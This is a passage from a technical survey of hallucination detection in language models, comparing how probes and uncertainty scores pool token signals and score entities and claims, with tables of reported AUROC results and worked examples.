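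Log-sum-exp did best on both models' long answers. It pools token scores, with a learned setting that places it between the mean and the maximum. HaMI also pools scores but did much worse on long answers. Log-sum-exp's success shows that pooling scores is not in itself a weakness, so the cause of HaMI's worse results may be its training loss or its fixed choice of the top 10%.

The feature-wise maximum added a median of only 0.5% to the response time because the detector can update 256 running maximums while the model writes. HaMI with sampling took 7 to 34 times as long on the short questions, and the difference in AUROC between the two methods was too small to be reliable in eight of the twelve combinations.

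### Why averaging weakens training

The researchers attribute the maximum's lead to the gradient, which measures how much the score $z$ changes when the detector's weights change. Training uses the gradient to decide how far to adjust each weight. Suppose a feature is active (above zero) on 5 of 100 tokens. Averaging divides its total by 100, so the mean is at most 5% of the feature's highest value, and the gradient shrinks in a similar way. The maximum avoids this shrinkage because it uses only the token where the feature is highest.

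Their theorem compares the two gradients for the same answer and the same weights:

$$\frac{\lVert\nabla z_{\text{max}}\rVert^2}{\lVert\nabla z_{\text{mean}}\rVert^2} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\sum_j \pi_j\,\alpha_j^2\,\kappa_j^2}.$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the share of tokens on which feature $j$ is active, and $\pi_j$ is that feature's share of the squared gradient under the maximum. The factor $\kappa_j$ corrects for differences in the length of the hidden-state vectors and was close to 1 in practice. If every feature is active on 5% of the tokens and $\kappa_j$ is 1, the squared gradient is at least 400 times as large under the maximum.

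Real features were much less selective. In the long answers, a typical feature was active on about half of the tokens, so the guaranteed ratio was only 2.1 to 2.5. The measured ratio was 15 to 17, and most of that must come from effects that the bound leaves out. The proof assumes that every active token has the highest feature value and that all the hidden states point in the same direction. But many tokens are only weakly active, and averaging vectors that point in different directions partly cancels them.

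A larger gradient doesn't necessarily produce a better detector. The theorem doesn't take into account whether the answer is right or wrong, and raising the learning rate would also enlarge the training steps. The researchers also trained with Adam, an optimiser that already rescales each weight's steps according to the size of its recent gradients.

The ratio also doesn't predict where the maximum helps. It was highest, at about 17, on the 70B model's long answers, where the two rules tied. On the 8B model's TriviaQA answers, which had a median length of five tokens, the ratio was about 3, but the maximum led by 0.027. Dilution should be mild in five tokens, so something else probably contributes to the lead.

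One possible explanation is that each rule encourages the detector to learn a different kind of feature. When the researchers applied the maximum directly to the raw hidden states and put the learned layer after the pooling, the maximum did worse than the mean in nine of the twelve combinations. Putting the learned layer first raised the maximum's AUROC by 0.007 to 0.057 but changed the mean's by no more than 0.002. This makes sense because a high number in a raw hidden state has no fixed connection to errors. If the learned layer comes first, training can find features that stay low on harmless tokens, which makes their maximum informative.

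Adding features also improved the detector. On TriviaQA with Llama 3.1 8B, taking the maximum gave an AUROC of 0.833 with one feature, 0.912 with eight and 0.924 with 256. With one feature, the detector can only rank answers by their most extreme token. With more, it can combine evidence from several tokens, as in answer C, although the mean also improved with more features, from 0.770 to 0.896.

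### Reading log-probabilities as a time series

Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026), in *HALT*, tested a similar choice of pooling rules and found that the maximum was the worst. Their detector needs only token probabilities. At each step of the answer, it takes the log-probabilities of the written token and 19 leading alternatives, and adds five numbers derived from them:

- the average of the 20 log-probabilities;
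- the rank of the written token among the alternatives;
- the entropy of all 20 tokens;
- the entropy of the alternatives alone;
- how much the uncertainty between the written token and its strongest rival has changed since the previous step.

A recurrent network then processes these 25 numbers for each token in turn, carrying a summary from one token to the next. It runs through the answer in both directions, so its output at each token can reflect what comes before and after. HALT ranks the tokens by the length of the network's output vector, averages the vectors of the top 15%, and computes the score from that average. For a 200-token answer, it averages 30 vectors.

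The researchers trained HALT on about 60,000 graded answers from four kinds of task and tested it on ten kinds. The main measure was macro-F1, which averages the F1 for wrong answers and the F1 for correct ones. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall at one fixed threshold.

Replacing HALT's pooling rule lowered macro-F1 on the validation data by these amounts:

| Pooling rule | Change in points |
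|---|---|
| Attention | −0.6 |
| Mean | −1.8 |
| Maximum | −2.4 |

Shapiro and colleagues take this as support for their view that the signal is concentrated in a small part of the answer. But varying the share of steps averaged from the top 5% to the top 50% changed the result by at most 0.8 points. If only a few steps carried the signal, averaging half of them should have diluted it more. The network has probably spread the information across the steps before pooling.

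Processing the whole sequence seemed to matter more than the pooling rule. With Llama 3.1 8B, HALT reached a macro-F1 of 0.670 on the test data, compared with 0.430 for the best detector that used only summary statistics of each answer, a logistic regression. With only the written token's log-probability at each step, HALT still reached 0.593. Much of the improvement therefore didn't depend on information about alternative tokens.

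HALT's lead over the logistic regression, 0.670 to 0.430, overstates how much better it ranks answers. The logistic regression did worse than random guessing in proportion to the class sizes, which gives 0.507. This can happen when a threshold chosen on some tasks doesn't suit others, even if the ranking is useful. Shapiro and colleagues also reported AUROC, which needs no threshold, on two subsets. HALT beat the best single summary statistic by 0.044 on RAGTruth (0.707 to 0.663) and by 0.074 on FAVA (0.613 to 0.539). Its leads in macro-F1 were larger, at 0.184 and 0.174.

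### Explaining the disagreement

The two studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the choice between maximum and mean.

| | *Max-pooling Network Revisited* | Shapiro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Input for each token | hidden state at one layer | 20 log-probabilities and five derived numbers |
| What the rule pools | features computed for each token separately | outputs of a network that has processed the whole answer |
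| Scored text | each model's own answers | answers from many sources |
| Labels | GPT-5 mini for short answers, web search for long ones | existing labels from people, rules and GPT-4, including for reasoning errors |
| Tuning | same budget for maximum and mean | other settings tuned with the top-15% rule |
| Measure | AUROC on test data | macro-F1 on validation data |
| Maximum minus mean | +1.5 to +2.1 points on short answers | −0.6 points |

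The simplest explanation for HALT's difference is noise. The maximum trailed the mean by only 0.6 points, and Shapiro and colleagues give no margin of error for the comparison. They also chose the network's size and other settings to suit their own pooling rule, so both alternatives might have improved with settings of their own.

A more technical explanation is that the networks' outputs have different ranges. A recurrent network of HALT's type produces values between −1 and 1. In a long answer, many of the 512 values may come close to 1 at some step whether the answer is right or wrong, so the maximum would do little to tell the two apart. The features in *Max-pooling Network Revisited* have no upper limit, and training can keep them at zero on most tokens.

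The source of the text could matter too. In HALT's main experiments, Llama assigned probabilities to the tokens of answers that it had mostly not written. Differences in style can then make ordinary words very improbable, as the SelfCheckGPT experiment with a substitute model showed, and this noise affects the maximum most. Length alone is a less likely cause, because the feature-wise maximum did at least as well as the mean on answers of 740 tokens.

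Nobody has tested these explanations by changing one difference at a time. The closest result adds to the conflict. A rule similar to HALT's, which learns to select the top tokens and discard the rest, averaged 0.857 on short answers when applied to hidden states, below both mean and maximum pooling. A pooling rule that works for one kind of input therefore may not work for another.

The same caution applies to a probe trained only on last tokens. It was not trained to score tokens such as a comma or the first half of a name, so taking its maximum over the whole answer gives every such token a chance to cause a false alarm. ICR Probe's outputs for single tokens, described earlier, illustrate this risk. In both a correct answer and a wrong one, the token with the strongest sign of an error was a space.

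### Learned attention and uncertain tokens

Attention pooling lets the detector learn how much weight to give each token. A small network gives every token a relevance value, a softmax turns these values into weights, and the detector averages the token vectors with those weights. In principle, the detector can learn to weight all tokens equally, which gives the mean, or to put nearly all the weight on one token. It can't reproduce the feature-wise maximum, because each token has one weight for all of its features.

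This flexibility brought little benefit on hidden states. On the short answers, mean pooling averaged 0.869, attention pooling 0.868, and attention pooling with an extra learned gate 0.873. On the long answers, plain attention pooling beat the mean by 0.010 for the 8B model and trailed it by 0.007 for the 70B model. This may be because good weights are difficult to learn from a few thousand graded answers.

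A detector can also apply attention across layers instead of tokens. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, 2025) uses the last token's hidden state from every layer. Its detector, CLAP, treats the layers as a sequence and learns which to emphasise. When CLAP and a linear probe on the final layer were both trained on greedy and sampled answers and tested on sampled ones, CLAP had the higher AUROC, averaged over three tasks, for all five models, by 0.002 to 0.031.

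The choice of training answers mattered more than the architecture. Adding up to ten sampled answers per question to the greedy ones raised CLAP's average AUROC on sampled answers from 0.779 to 0.845, and the linear probe's from 0.770 to 0.830. Training on several answers to the same question may teach a detector to judge the answer instead of the question's difficulty. The added answers also made the training set much larger, which could explain part of the gain.

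In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) select the tokens to pool by uncertainty instead of learning which to choose. They compute the lack-of-evidence measure from LogTokU for each token, use it to select several tokens, average their hidden states and train a probe on the average. The table gives the average AUROC over three models (Fanar1-9b, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma3-12B) and three datasets.

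| Hidden states that the probe receives | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Average over selected tokens | 0.768 |
| Last token | 0.768 |
| Exact answer token | 0.754 |
| Single token with the highest or lowest uncertainty | 0.724 |

Averaging over selected tokens and using the last token were each best in four of the nine combinations. Zhou and colleagues conclude that high-uncertainty tokens are especially informative, but one of their strongest selections on TriviaQA combined the last token with the five *least* uncertain ones. A comparison with randomly selected tokens would show whether selecting by uncertainty helps. The prompt asked for the shortest possible answers, so five tokens may have been most of the answer.

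The short answers probably also explain why the exact answer token did worse than the last token here, contrary to Orgad and colleagues' results. When a response contains only the answer, its last token comes directly after the answer and can summarise it.

### New questions and new models

Niu and colleagues trained HaMI on one question set and tested it on others, where it beat the last-token probe by 7% to 9%. They presented this as evidence that the method generalises well, but a test in *Max-pooling Network Revisited* suggests that most of the improvement came from sampling. The test compared detectors trained on three question sets with detectors trained on a fourth, and evaluated both on the fourth.

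| Detector | Average loss in AUROC |
|---|---|
| HaMI with sampling | 0.019 |
| Maximum of each feature | 0.036 |
| Mean of each feature | 0.040 |
| HaMI without sampling | 0.046 |

HaMI transferred best with sampling and worst without it. Agreement among samples comes from the new questions, so it doesn't depend on the detector's training data. The maximum still beat the mean in all twelve combinations, but it lost 0.120 on biomedical questions with Llama 3.1 8B. These tests also covered only short factual questions.

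Attention over tokens seems to transfer less well than attention over layers. When Suresh and colleagues compared the two, CLAP, which attends over layers, did better on unfamiliar data. But the detectors received different hidden states, so the attention weights may not have caused the difference. CLAP also transferred poorly in some cases. With Llama-7B, its AUROC was 0.820 on TriviaQA but only 0.574 when the same detector judged answers about which country a city is in.

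Moving a detector to a different language model is harder still. HALT's macro-F1 fell from 0.670 to 0.540 when a detector trained on Llama's log-probabilities was tested on those of Qwen 2.5 7B, and from 0.627 to 0.51 when a detector trained on Qwen was tested on Llama. Both results are barely above the 0.507 expected from random guessing. Shapiro and colleagues attribute the drop to differences in how models spread their probabilities, and recommend training a separate detector for each model, which took them 10 to 25 minutes on one GPU. Detectors that read hidden states have to be trained separately in practice, because the size of hidden states and the meaning of their components differ between models.

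## Scoring names and short spans

A detector trained on whole-answer grades has to infer which words made an answer wrong. Labels on shorter spans leave much less to infer, and a detector trained on them can show users which part of a long answer to distrust. Names, dates, numbers and citations, which researchers call entities, are convenient to label because each occupies a definite run of tokens.

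Scoring entities also allows early warnings, because a detector can score "Burlington" as soon as the model has written it. Checking a full claim usually means waiting for the end of the sentence and rewording it, which breaks the link to the original tokens.

### Labelling entities in long answers

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, needed long answers full of checkable details. They started with LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts, and added about ten times as many of their own, called LongFact++. The new prompts cover narrow academic topics, famous people, landmark court cases and research questions that call for citations. Each prompt asked for as many specific names, numbers and dates as possible.

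Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, then read every answer. It copied out each entity, looked for evidence and labeled the entity "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". The researchers counted the last two as hallucinated. They discarded any span that didn't match the answer word for word, because Claude sometimes quoted text that wasn't there. In Llama-3.1-8B's answers, the median span was 5 tokens long, and 90% had 13 or fewer.

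The labels are noisy. A person who checked 50 spans agreed with the label on 84% of them. The researchers also planted 904 errors in 100 reworded Wikipedia passages. The annotator caught 81% of these errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unaltered entities it extracted. It correctly labelled every planted error it extracted, so the only errors it missed were those it never extracted, and these look like harmless text during training.

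### Training when the label is longer than the error

The detector is a linear probe that reads the hidden state $\mathbf{h}_i$ of every token, 95% of the way up the model's layers:

$$p_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}_i + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The value $p_i$ estimates the probability that token $i$ belongs to a hallucinated entity.

A span is often longer than the error in it, which causes a problem if we train the probe by giving every token the label of its span. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong. Suppose the probe gives "born" and "in" 0.05 each, "20" 0.10 and "02" 0.90, which is what we would want. The usual loss for a token labelled as hallucinated is $-\log p_i$, so the total loss over the four tokens is 8.4. Nearly all of it comes from the probe's low scores on the three harmless tokens.

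Obeso and colleagues therefore add a loss that depends only on the highest score in the span. For the unsupported span "born in 2002", it is $-\log 0.90$, or 0.11. For a supported span, it is $-\log(1 - \max p_i)$, which is small only if every token scores low. The loss assumes that at least one token in an unsupported span should score high, as response-level training assumes for a wrong answer. This is easier to learn from in a span because that token is one of about five instead of several hundred.

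The two losses are combined as

$$\text{loss} = (1-\omega)\sum_i w_i\,\text{CE}(y_i, p_i) \;+\; \omega\sum_s \text{CE}\Bigl(y_s,\ \max_{i \in s} p_i\Bigr),$$

where CE is the loss just described, $y$ is the label (1 for hallucinated) and $s$ runs over the labelled spans. Tokens outside all spans have $y_i = 0$. The weight $w_i$ is 10 inside a span and 1 outside, which limits the damage from errors that the annotator missed. Training starts with $\omega = 0$, when every token provides feedback, and moves gradually to $\omega = 1$, when only the highest-scoring token in each span counts.

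A second version of the detector also trains LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights inserted into the model's layers. In both versions, an entity's score is the highest $p_i$ among its tokens.

### Results on long answers

The baselines were perplexity, entropy and semantic entropy. Perplexity and entropy were likewise scored by their maximum within the entity. Semantic entropy was computed from ten continuations, sampled after cutting the answer off just before the entity. Each cell gives the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B, then for Llama-3.3-70B.

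| Method | LongFact | HealthBench (medical) | TriviaQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.76 / 0.71 | 0.65 / 0.64 | 0.90 / 0.81 | 0.71 / 0.78 |
| Entropy | 0.74 / 0.71 | 0.67 / 0.65 | 0.94 / 0.84 | 0.78 / 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.72 / 0.71 | 0.65 / 0.60 | 0.91 / 0.81 | 0.85 / 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.85 / 0.87 | 0.86 / 0.87 | 0.92 / 0.95 | 0.85 / 0.86 |
| Probe with LoRA | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.91 | 0.97 / 0.98 | 0.88 / 0.88 |

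The probes' lead was large on long answers and smaller on trivia, where plain entropy beat the linear probe for the 8B model. The trivia test also included only questions that the model got right in all five samples or wrong in all five, so a probe could do well just by recognising hard questions.

Three other models gave similar results on LongFact, although each of their probes was trained on only 2,000 labelled answers instead of about 25,000. Probes with LoRA reached an AUROC of 0.87 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.89 for both Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B. Linear probes reached 0.82 to 0.85.

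Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, report higher figures with the same kind of labels. They used a small multilayer network as the probe and replaced the maximum in the training loss with a softmax-weighted average over the span. For Qwen2.5-7B on LongFact, the AUROC was 0.953, against 0.902 for their linear probe. These numbers should be read with caution because each probe's AUROC and accuracy are identical to four decimals, which looks like a copying error, and perplexity scored below chance, at 0.46.

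A detector with a high AUROC still makes many mistakes in a long text. Obeso and colleagues' LoRA probes caught 68% and 72% of hallucinated entities on LongFact at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of supported ones. In an answer with 40 supported entities and 10 hallucinated ones, those rates would produce about seven correct flags and four false alarms.

The researchers also used the probe to interrupt a model as it wrote. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, they made Llama-3.3-70B decline to answer whenever any token scored above 0.5. Wrong answers fell from 55% of all questions to 9%, but correct answers also fell, from 21% to 10%.

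Another drawback of LoRA is that the adapters change the model that writes the text. They lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 70.9% to 63.4%. Adding a penalty on changes to the model's output probabilities raised the score to 71.2% and kept the AUROC at 0.89.

On long answers, the AUROC covers only the entities that the annotator extracted. A probe could also give high scores to ordinary words without lowering its AUROC, though this would annoy a user. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) address this in *Features as Rewards* by training two probes on answers to LongFact++ prompts. One predicts where entities begin and end, and the other pools the hidden states within each entity by learned attention to predict whether the entity is false. They found the two-step design critical for reliable detection.

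### Transfer to other tasks and models

Probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 AUROC of trivia-trained probes on trivia, but trivia-trained probes stayed about 0.10 behind the long-answer probes on long answers, however many examples they had. This is inconvenient because short answers are much easier to label.

The MATH result is more surprising, because the training data contained no maths solutions and the solutions have no entities. Each solution's score was the highest score of any of its tokens. This probe had learned to give low scores to text outside the labelled spans, which probably reduced false alarms.

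Probes also worked on text written by another model, usually losing only 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC. Since the reading model had not generated the name, the probe must rely at least partly on information the reading model has learned about the subject, not just on uncertainty from generating the name. Probes on larger models did better, which is consistent with this explanation, although their adapters also had more trainable weights.

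*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) casts doubt on how far this transfer extends. It took the probes that Obeso and colleagues had released, tested them on other long-form datasets, where answers averaged about 38 words, and found that they performed close to chance. The results may conflict because the HealthBench labels came from the same annotator as the training labels, so a probe that had learned the annotator's habits could score well on HealthBench by reproducing them.

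### Uncertainty scores on biographies

*Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) tests how well scores that need no training can locate errors. Its dataset, HalluEntity, consists of 157 biographies by ChatGPT whose individual facts were already labeled true or false. GPT-4o mapped these labels onto the text, and the researchers checked the result. In "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia", the date is right and the place is wrong, so only "Ramos Mejia" counts as hallucinated.

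The dataset uses "entity" loosely, for any meaningful unit, including words such as "he" and "on". There are 18,785 units with an average length of 1.63 words, and 15% are hallucinated. Yeh and colleagues computed five scores for every token and averaged each score over the unit:

- **Surprise** and **entropy**, as defined earlier.
- **Claim-Conditioned Probability (CCP)**, which compares the written token only with alternatives that a language-inference model judges to mean the same or to contradict it.
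- **SAR**, which weights surprise by relevance, as TokenSAR does.
- **Focus**, which gives zero to everything except keywords. For a keyword, it adds surprise to a measure based on entropy, after adjusting for how common each word is. It then adds 0.9 times an average of the earlier tokens' scores, weighted by attention, so doubt about one word carries over to later words that depend on it.

The table gives results with Llama3-8B. Precision and recall are at the threshold with the best F1.

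| Score | AUROC | Precision-recall area | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| CCP | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Focus | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.66 |

Surprise, entropy and CCP flagged far too much. CCP's best threshold flagged everything, which gives a precision equal to the 15% base rate. SAR flagged too little and missed about half of the errors, partly because it gives low weights to names such as "Santa Cruz". Focus had the best balance, but more than 60% of its flags were wrong.

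The choice of model mattered much less than the choice of score. Across 17 models from 2.7 to 141 billion parameters, surprise ranged from 0.54 to 0.62 and Focus from 0.74 to 0.79.

The hallucination rate rose through the sentence, from 9% among the first six words to 25% in the middle and 36% among the last six. Surprise followed almost the opposite pattern, with many false alarms at the start, because a sentence can begin in many ways, and more misses towards the end. Focus missed fewer errors late in the sentence because it carries uncertainty forward from earlier words, but it also raised more false alarms there.

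Hallucination rates also varied by word type, at about 31% for proper nouns, 36% for numbers and 12% for prepositions. Names of people were an exception at 13%, probably because the prompt supplied the subject's name. Focus caught most false names but also flagged many correct ones, and it tended to miss errors in verbs and adverbs. Some of its high AUROC may therefore come from separating keywords from words like "on", which are rarely labelled false. Comparing Focus with a baseline that flags every keyword would show how large this effect is.

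Surprise did much better in Obeso and colleagues' experiments, with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.76 on LongFact. Perplexity ranks entities there in the same order as surprise. Several differences in method could explain the gap. Obeso and colleagues scored each model's own text, left out function words and took the maximum over the entity, while Yeh and colleagues had other models score ChatGPT's text, included function words and took the mean.

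The later *Enoki* (2026) extracts facts from the text and verifies them explicitly. On HalluEntity, its best pipeline had an AUROC of 0.80, barely above Focus, but its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.55, compared with 0.40 for Focus. A user who checks only the most suspicious items would notice that difference.

### Why the first token matters

As with "New Haven", the first token of a name usually makes the rest predictable. Suppose a model is uncertain who wrote *The House of the Spirits* and answers "Gabriel García Márquez" instead of Isabel Allende. Its uncertainty shows at "Gabriel" but hardly at the later tokens, whose probabilities reflect only how predictable the rest of the name is.

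The table compares this wrong answer with a correct one-word name and with a date in which only the year is wrong. The probabilities are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Span | Probabilities | Mean surprise | First token | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gabriel García Márquez (wrong) | 0.30, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.41 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 12 March 1941 (wrong year) | 0.95, 0.95, 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1.39 |
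| Borges (correct) | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The mean token uncertainty is lower for both wrong spans than for the correct one, because each wrong span has two confident tokens that offset the doubtful one. Using only the first token's uncertainty catches the wrong author but misses the wrong year. The maximum catches both. It can still flag a correct name that has an unusual spelling, or miss a wrong author if the model was confident from the start.

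*First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* measured the effect in RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on source documents, with unsupported spans marked. For three sizes of Llama 2 and for Mistral 7B, entropy and perplexity separated the first token of an unsupported span from supported tokens with an AUROC close to 0.8. For later tokens in the span, the AUROC was only slightly above 0.5. The median span was six to eight tokens long, so a plain average over a typical span combines one informative token with five to seven that carry little signal. The first token's advantage also varied a lot between answers.

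Hidden states also seem to signal an error more clearly at the start of a false span than later in it. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, trained a small network to label each token as the start of a false span, its continuation or neither. With SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was 0.900 for starts and 0.716 for continuations. Orgad and colleagues found that the last token of an answer is the best place for a probe, but they probed the end of short answers, whereas the false spans in this test averaged about 12 tokens and included many ordinary words. That difference may explain the apparent conflict. Gupta and Buscaldi's result also comes from a single training run.

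The worked example may overstate how much the pooling rule matters for real names. In the MARS experiment described earlier, dividing a name's weight equally among its tokens did as well as giving it all to the most uncertain one. Many names have only one or two tokens, so there are few confident tokens to dilute an uncertain one.

A detector can also use the first token's signal to help score its neighbours. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) found that in RAGTruth, a word after a false word was also false 90% of the time, against 0.6% for a word after a correct one. Itkin trained detectors on 33 features per word, such as overlap with the source document and another model's surprise. A classifier that judged each word separately had an AUROC of 0.730, and a recurrent network that read the whole sequence reached 0.840. With the words in random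 order, the network reached only 0.791, so word order accounts for a large part of the gain. A version that read only forwards, as a live detector must, scored 0.802. *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) also smooths its token scores because false words tend to occur together.

### Errors that no name carries

If a model writes "YouTube bought Google in 2006", both companies exist and the year is correct, so checking each item separately would miss that the model reversed who bought whom. Obeso and colleagues reduced this problem by telling the annotator that an entity must be correct in its context. If an answer gives Burlington as Vermont's capital, "Burlington" therefore counts as a hallucinated entity, although the city exists.

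When no single entity was wrong, the annotator sometimes marked a whole phrase, such as "never ratified by the U.S. Senate due to opposition from" a named senator. These labels catch some false relations, but they lack the short, clear boundaries that made entities attractive. The method also doesn't explicitly target faulty reasoning or contradictions of a source document, although its result on MATH was encouraging.

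HalluEntity has a similar gap. When a true fact and a false one share words such as "was born", its labelling rules mark the shared words as correct. Focus gives no score of its own to words outside its keyword list. Both can therefore miss a wrong verb or an omitted "not". Covering the relation itself requires scoring a full statement, which again means rewording and waiting for the end of the sentence.

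## Scoring individual claims

A method can score whole claims to catch false relations as well as false names. It first splits the answer into short statements, then gathers evidence about each one.

### Splitting an answer into claims

A language model usually splits the answer into claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) told Gemini-2.5-Flash to break every sentence into facts with a subject, a verb and an object, and to replace pronouns with names. Answers averaging 80 to 156 words produced 22 to 32 claims, about five per sentence.

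Splitting an answer too finely can count one mistake more than once. One example in their prompt turns a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins into eight claims, three of which overlap: he was the Command Module Pilot, he was the pilot for Apollo 11, and he was the pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969. If the answer had named Apollo 12 instead, two of the three would be false. Claims can also be left too broad. *IUQ* gives the example of a claim that a man was born in 1976 in Osaka, Japan, which would count as false even if only the city were wrong.

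A claim can also lose its context. For example, a reader can't interpret "He won it twice" without the sentences before it. Two members of Bouchard's team checked 410 claims from 15 answers and found 13 that a reader couldn't interpret alone. They also found one claim that misrepresented the answer, and three claims were missing. These error rates are low, but the answers were short.

Methods that read token probabilities must also trace each claim back to the words the model wrote. Those words can be far apart. In "Katherine Ryan was a comedian, writer and presenter", the claim that she was a presenter uses the start and end of the sentence. Sometimes the extractor uses a word that isn't in the answer, so the claim can't be matched. In *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024) could not match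 about 5% of the claims from one model, Vicuna 13B, and left them out. A working product would have to score those claims some other way.

Claims also share words, which complicates highlighting. "Katherine Ryan was" belongs to all three claims in the example. Fadeeva and colleagues don't highlight a word that belongs to both a reliable and an unreliable claim, so only the words specific to the unreliable claim are highlighted.

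### Claim-Conditioned Probability

A model's uncertainty about the next word can concern which fact to state, how to word it, or what the fact is. Only the last kind suggests an error. Claim-Conditioned Probability (CCP), a method from Fadeeva and colleagues, is meant to remove the other two.

For each word in a claim, CCP takes the ten most probable candidates for that position. It puts each candidate in place of the written word, keeps the part of the claim that comes before it, and asks a language-inference model how the new text relates to the original. Candidates that preserve the meaning form a set $E$, and candidates that contradict it form a set $C$. If candidate $k$ has probability $p_k$, then

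$$\text{CCP}_{\text{word}} = \frac{\sum_{k \in E} p_k}{\sum_{k \in E} p_k + \sum_{k \in C} p_k}.$$

CCP ignores candidates that do neither, because they would have started a different claim. Suppose a model writes "The film came out in autumn". The table gives invented probabilities for the last word.

| Candidate | Probability | Relation to the written claim | Role in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
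| autumn | 0.35 | same meaning | top and bottom |
| 1994 | 0.30 | neither | none |
| fall | 0.10 | same meaning | top and bottom |
| spring | 0.10 | contradiction | bottom only |
| summer | 0.05 | contradiction | bottom only |

The result is 0.45 divided by 0.60, or 0.75. The probability of "autumn" alone is only 0.35, but another 0.30 went to "1994", a year that could also be true. If that 0.30 had gone to "winter" instead, CCP would fall to 0.50, while the plain probability would still be 0.35.

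The uncertainty of the whole claim is 1 minus the product over its words:

$$\text{uncertainty} = 1 - \prod_j \text{CCP}_{\text{word}}(x_j).$$

Function words automatically get a value of 1. If "film" has 0.98 and "came" has 0.95, the claim's uncertainty is 1 − 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.75, or 0.30.

Fadeeva and colleagues tested CCP on biographies of 100 famous people. FactScore, an automatic checker with access to Wikipedia, labelled the English claims. The table gives AUROC.

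| Score | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 13B | Jais 13B | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Sequence probability of the claim | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Highest token entropy in the claim | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Asking the model if the claim is true | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

CCP scored highest in every case, although 0.66 is modest. GPT-3.5's interface returned only five candidates per position, which probably lowered CCP's score. In a separate experiment, cutting the candidates from ten to five lowered AUROC by 0.02.

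Other experiments changed one part of the method at a time. Giving function words a fixed value of 1 raised CCP's AUROC by 0.03 but improved plain sequence probability only slightly. This is close to the direct test of boilerplate that is missing from studies of relevance weights, and it suggests that function words do limited harm within a claim. Showing the language-inference model the whole preceding sentence, instead of only the claim, lowered AUROC by more than 0.07. Multiplying the word scores worked slightly better than taking their minimum or average, which makes sense because one wrong word is enough to make a claim false.

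On 100 Vicuna claims that people had labelled, CCP, which uses the model's own probabilities, reached 0.78. FactScore itself, which has access to Wikipedia, reached 0.72. With only 100 claims, most of them true, this difference could easily be chance.

### A larger test of CCP and a cheaper substitute

*Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026) tested CCP on 16 models in English, French, German and Spanish, using 698 human-annotated answers with 9,359 claims. CCP had the best overall AUROC of the methods compared, and for every method, multiplying over tokens was again the best way to pool.

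CCP's computational overhead was much higher in the newer test than in the original paper. Fadeeva and colleagues measured an increase of 3% to 8% over generating the text, not counting claim extraction. When Dentan and colleagues tested CCP, the settings that matched their own method added 46% on a GPU and up to 369% on an ordinary processor. The two teams used different hardware and ran the models differently, so the overhead seems to depend heavily on the set-up. Fadeeva and colleagues also found no loss in performance with a small language-inference model of 22 million parameters, while Dentan and colleagues found that good results required a larger one.

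Their substitute, KTC, counts which tokens appear next to each candidate in Wikipedia instead of using language inference. Two prices such as "499" and "699" have similar neighbours because one can replace the other in a sentence, and KTC treats this similarity as a sign of contradiction. "An" and "the" have different neighbours, so uncertainty between them counts for less. KTC then combines these relations with the candidates' probabilities into one entropy score per token.

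KTC added 5.6% to the generation time without a GPU. It ranked claims slightly worse than CCP overall but did better among the claims it scored as most doubtful. Up to the point where each method had caught a fifth of the false claims, average precision was 0.78 for KTC and 0.69 for CCP. The contradiction step adds little to KTC's performance. Plain entropy over the candidates' probabilities gave an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.452, and adding contradictions raised it to 0.476.

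### Asking a short question about each claim

Once a model has wrongly described someone as a painter, it may add an art school, a first exhibition and a prize. The later claims fit the earlier ones, so their tokens can have high probabilities even if all the claims are false.

In *IUQ*, the model that wrote the answer also extracts its claims and writes up to three questions about each one. It then answers every question several times in a fresh session, without seeing the original text. For GPT-4o, 4,759 claims about people led to 10,433 questions and 31,299 answers.

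One score in the study uses the token probabilities of these short answers. If $Q_c$ is the set of questions about claim $c$, and $A_q$ the set of answers to question $q$, the uncertainty is

$$U_A(c) = \frac{1}{|Q_c|}\sum_{q \in Q_c}\frac{1}{|A_q|}\sum_{a \in A_q} H(a),$$

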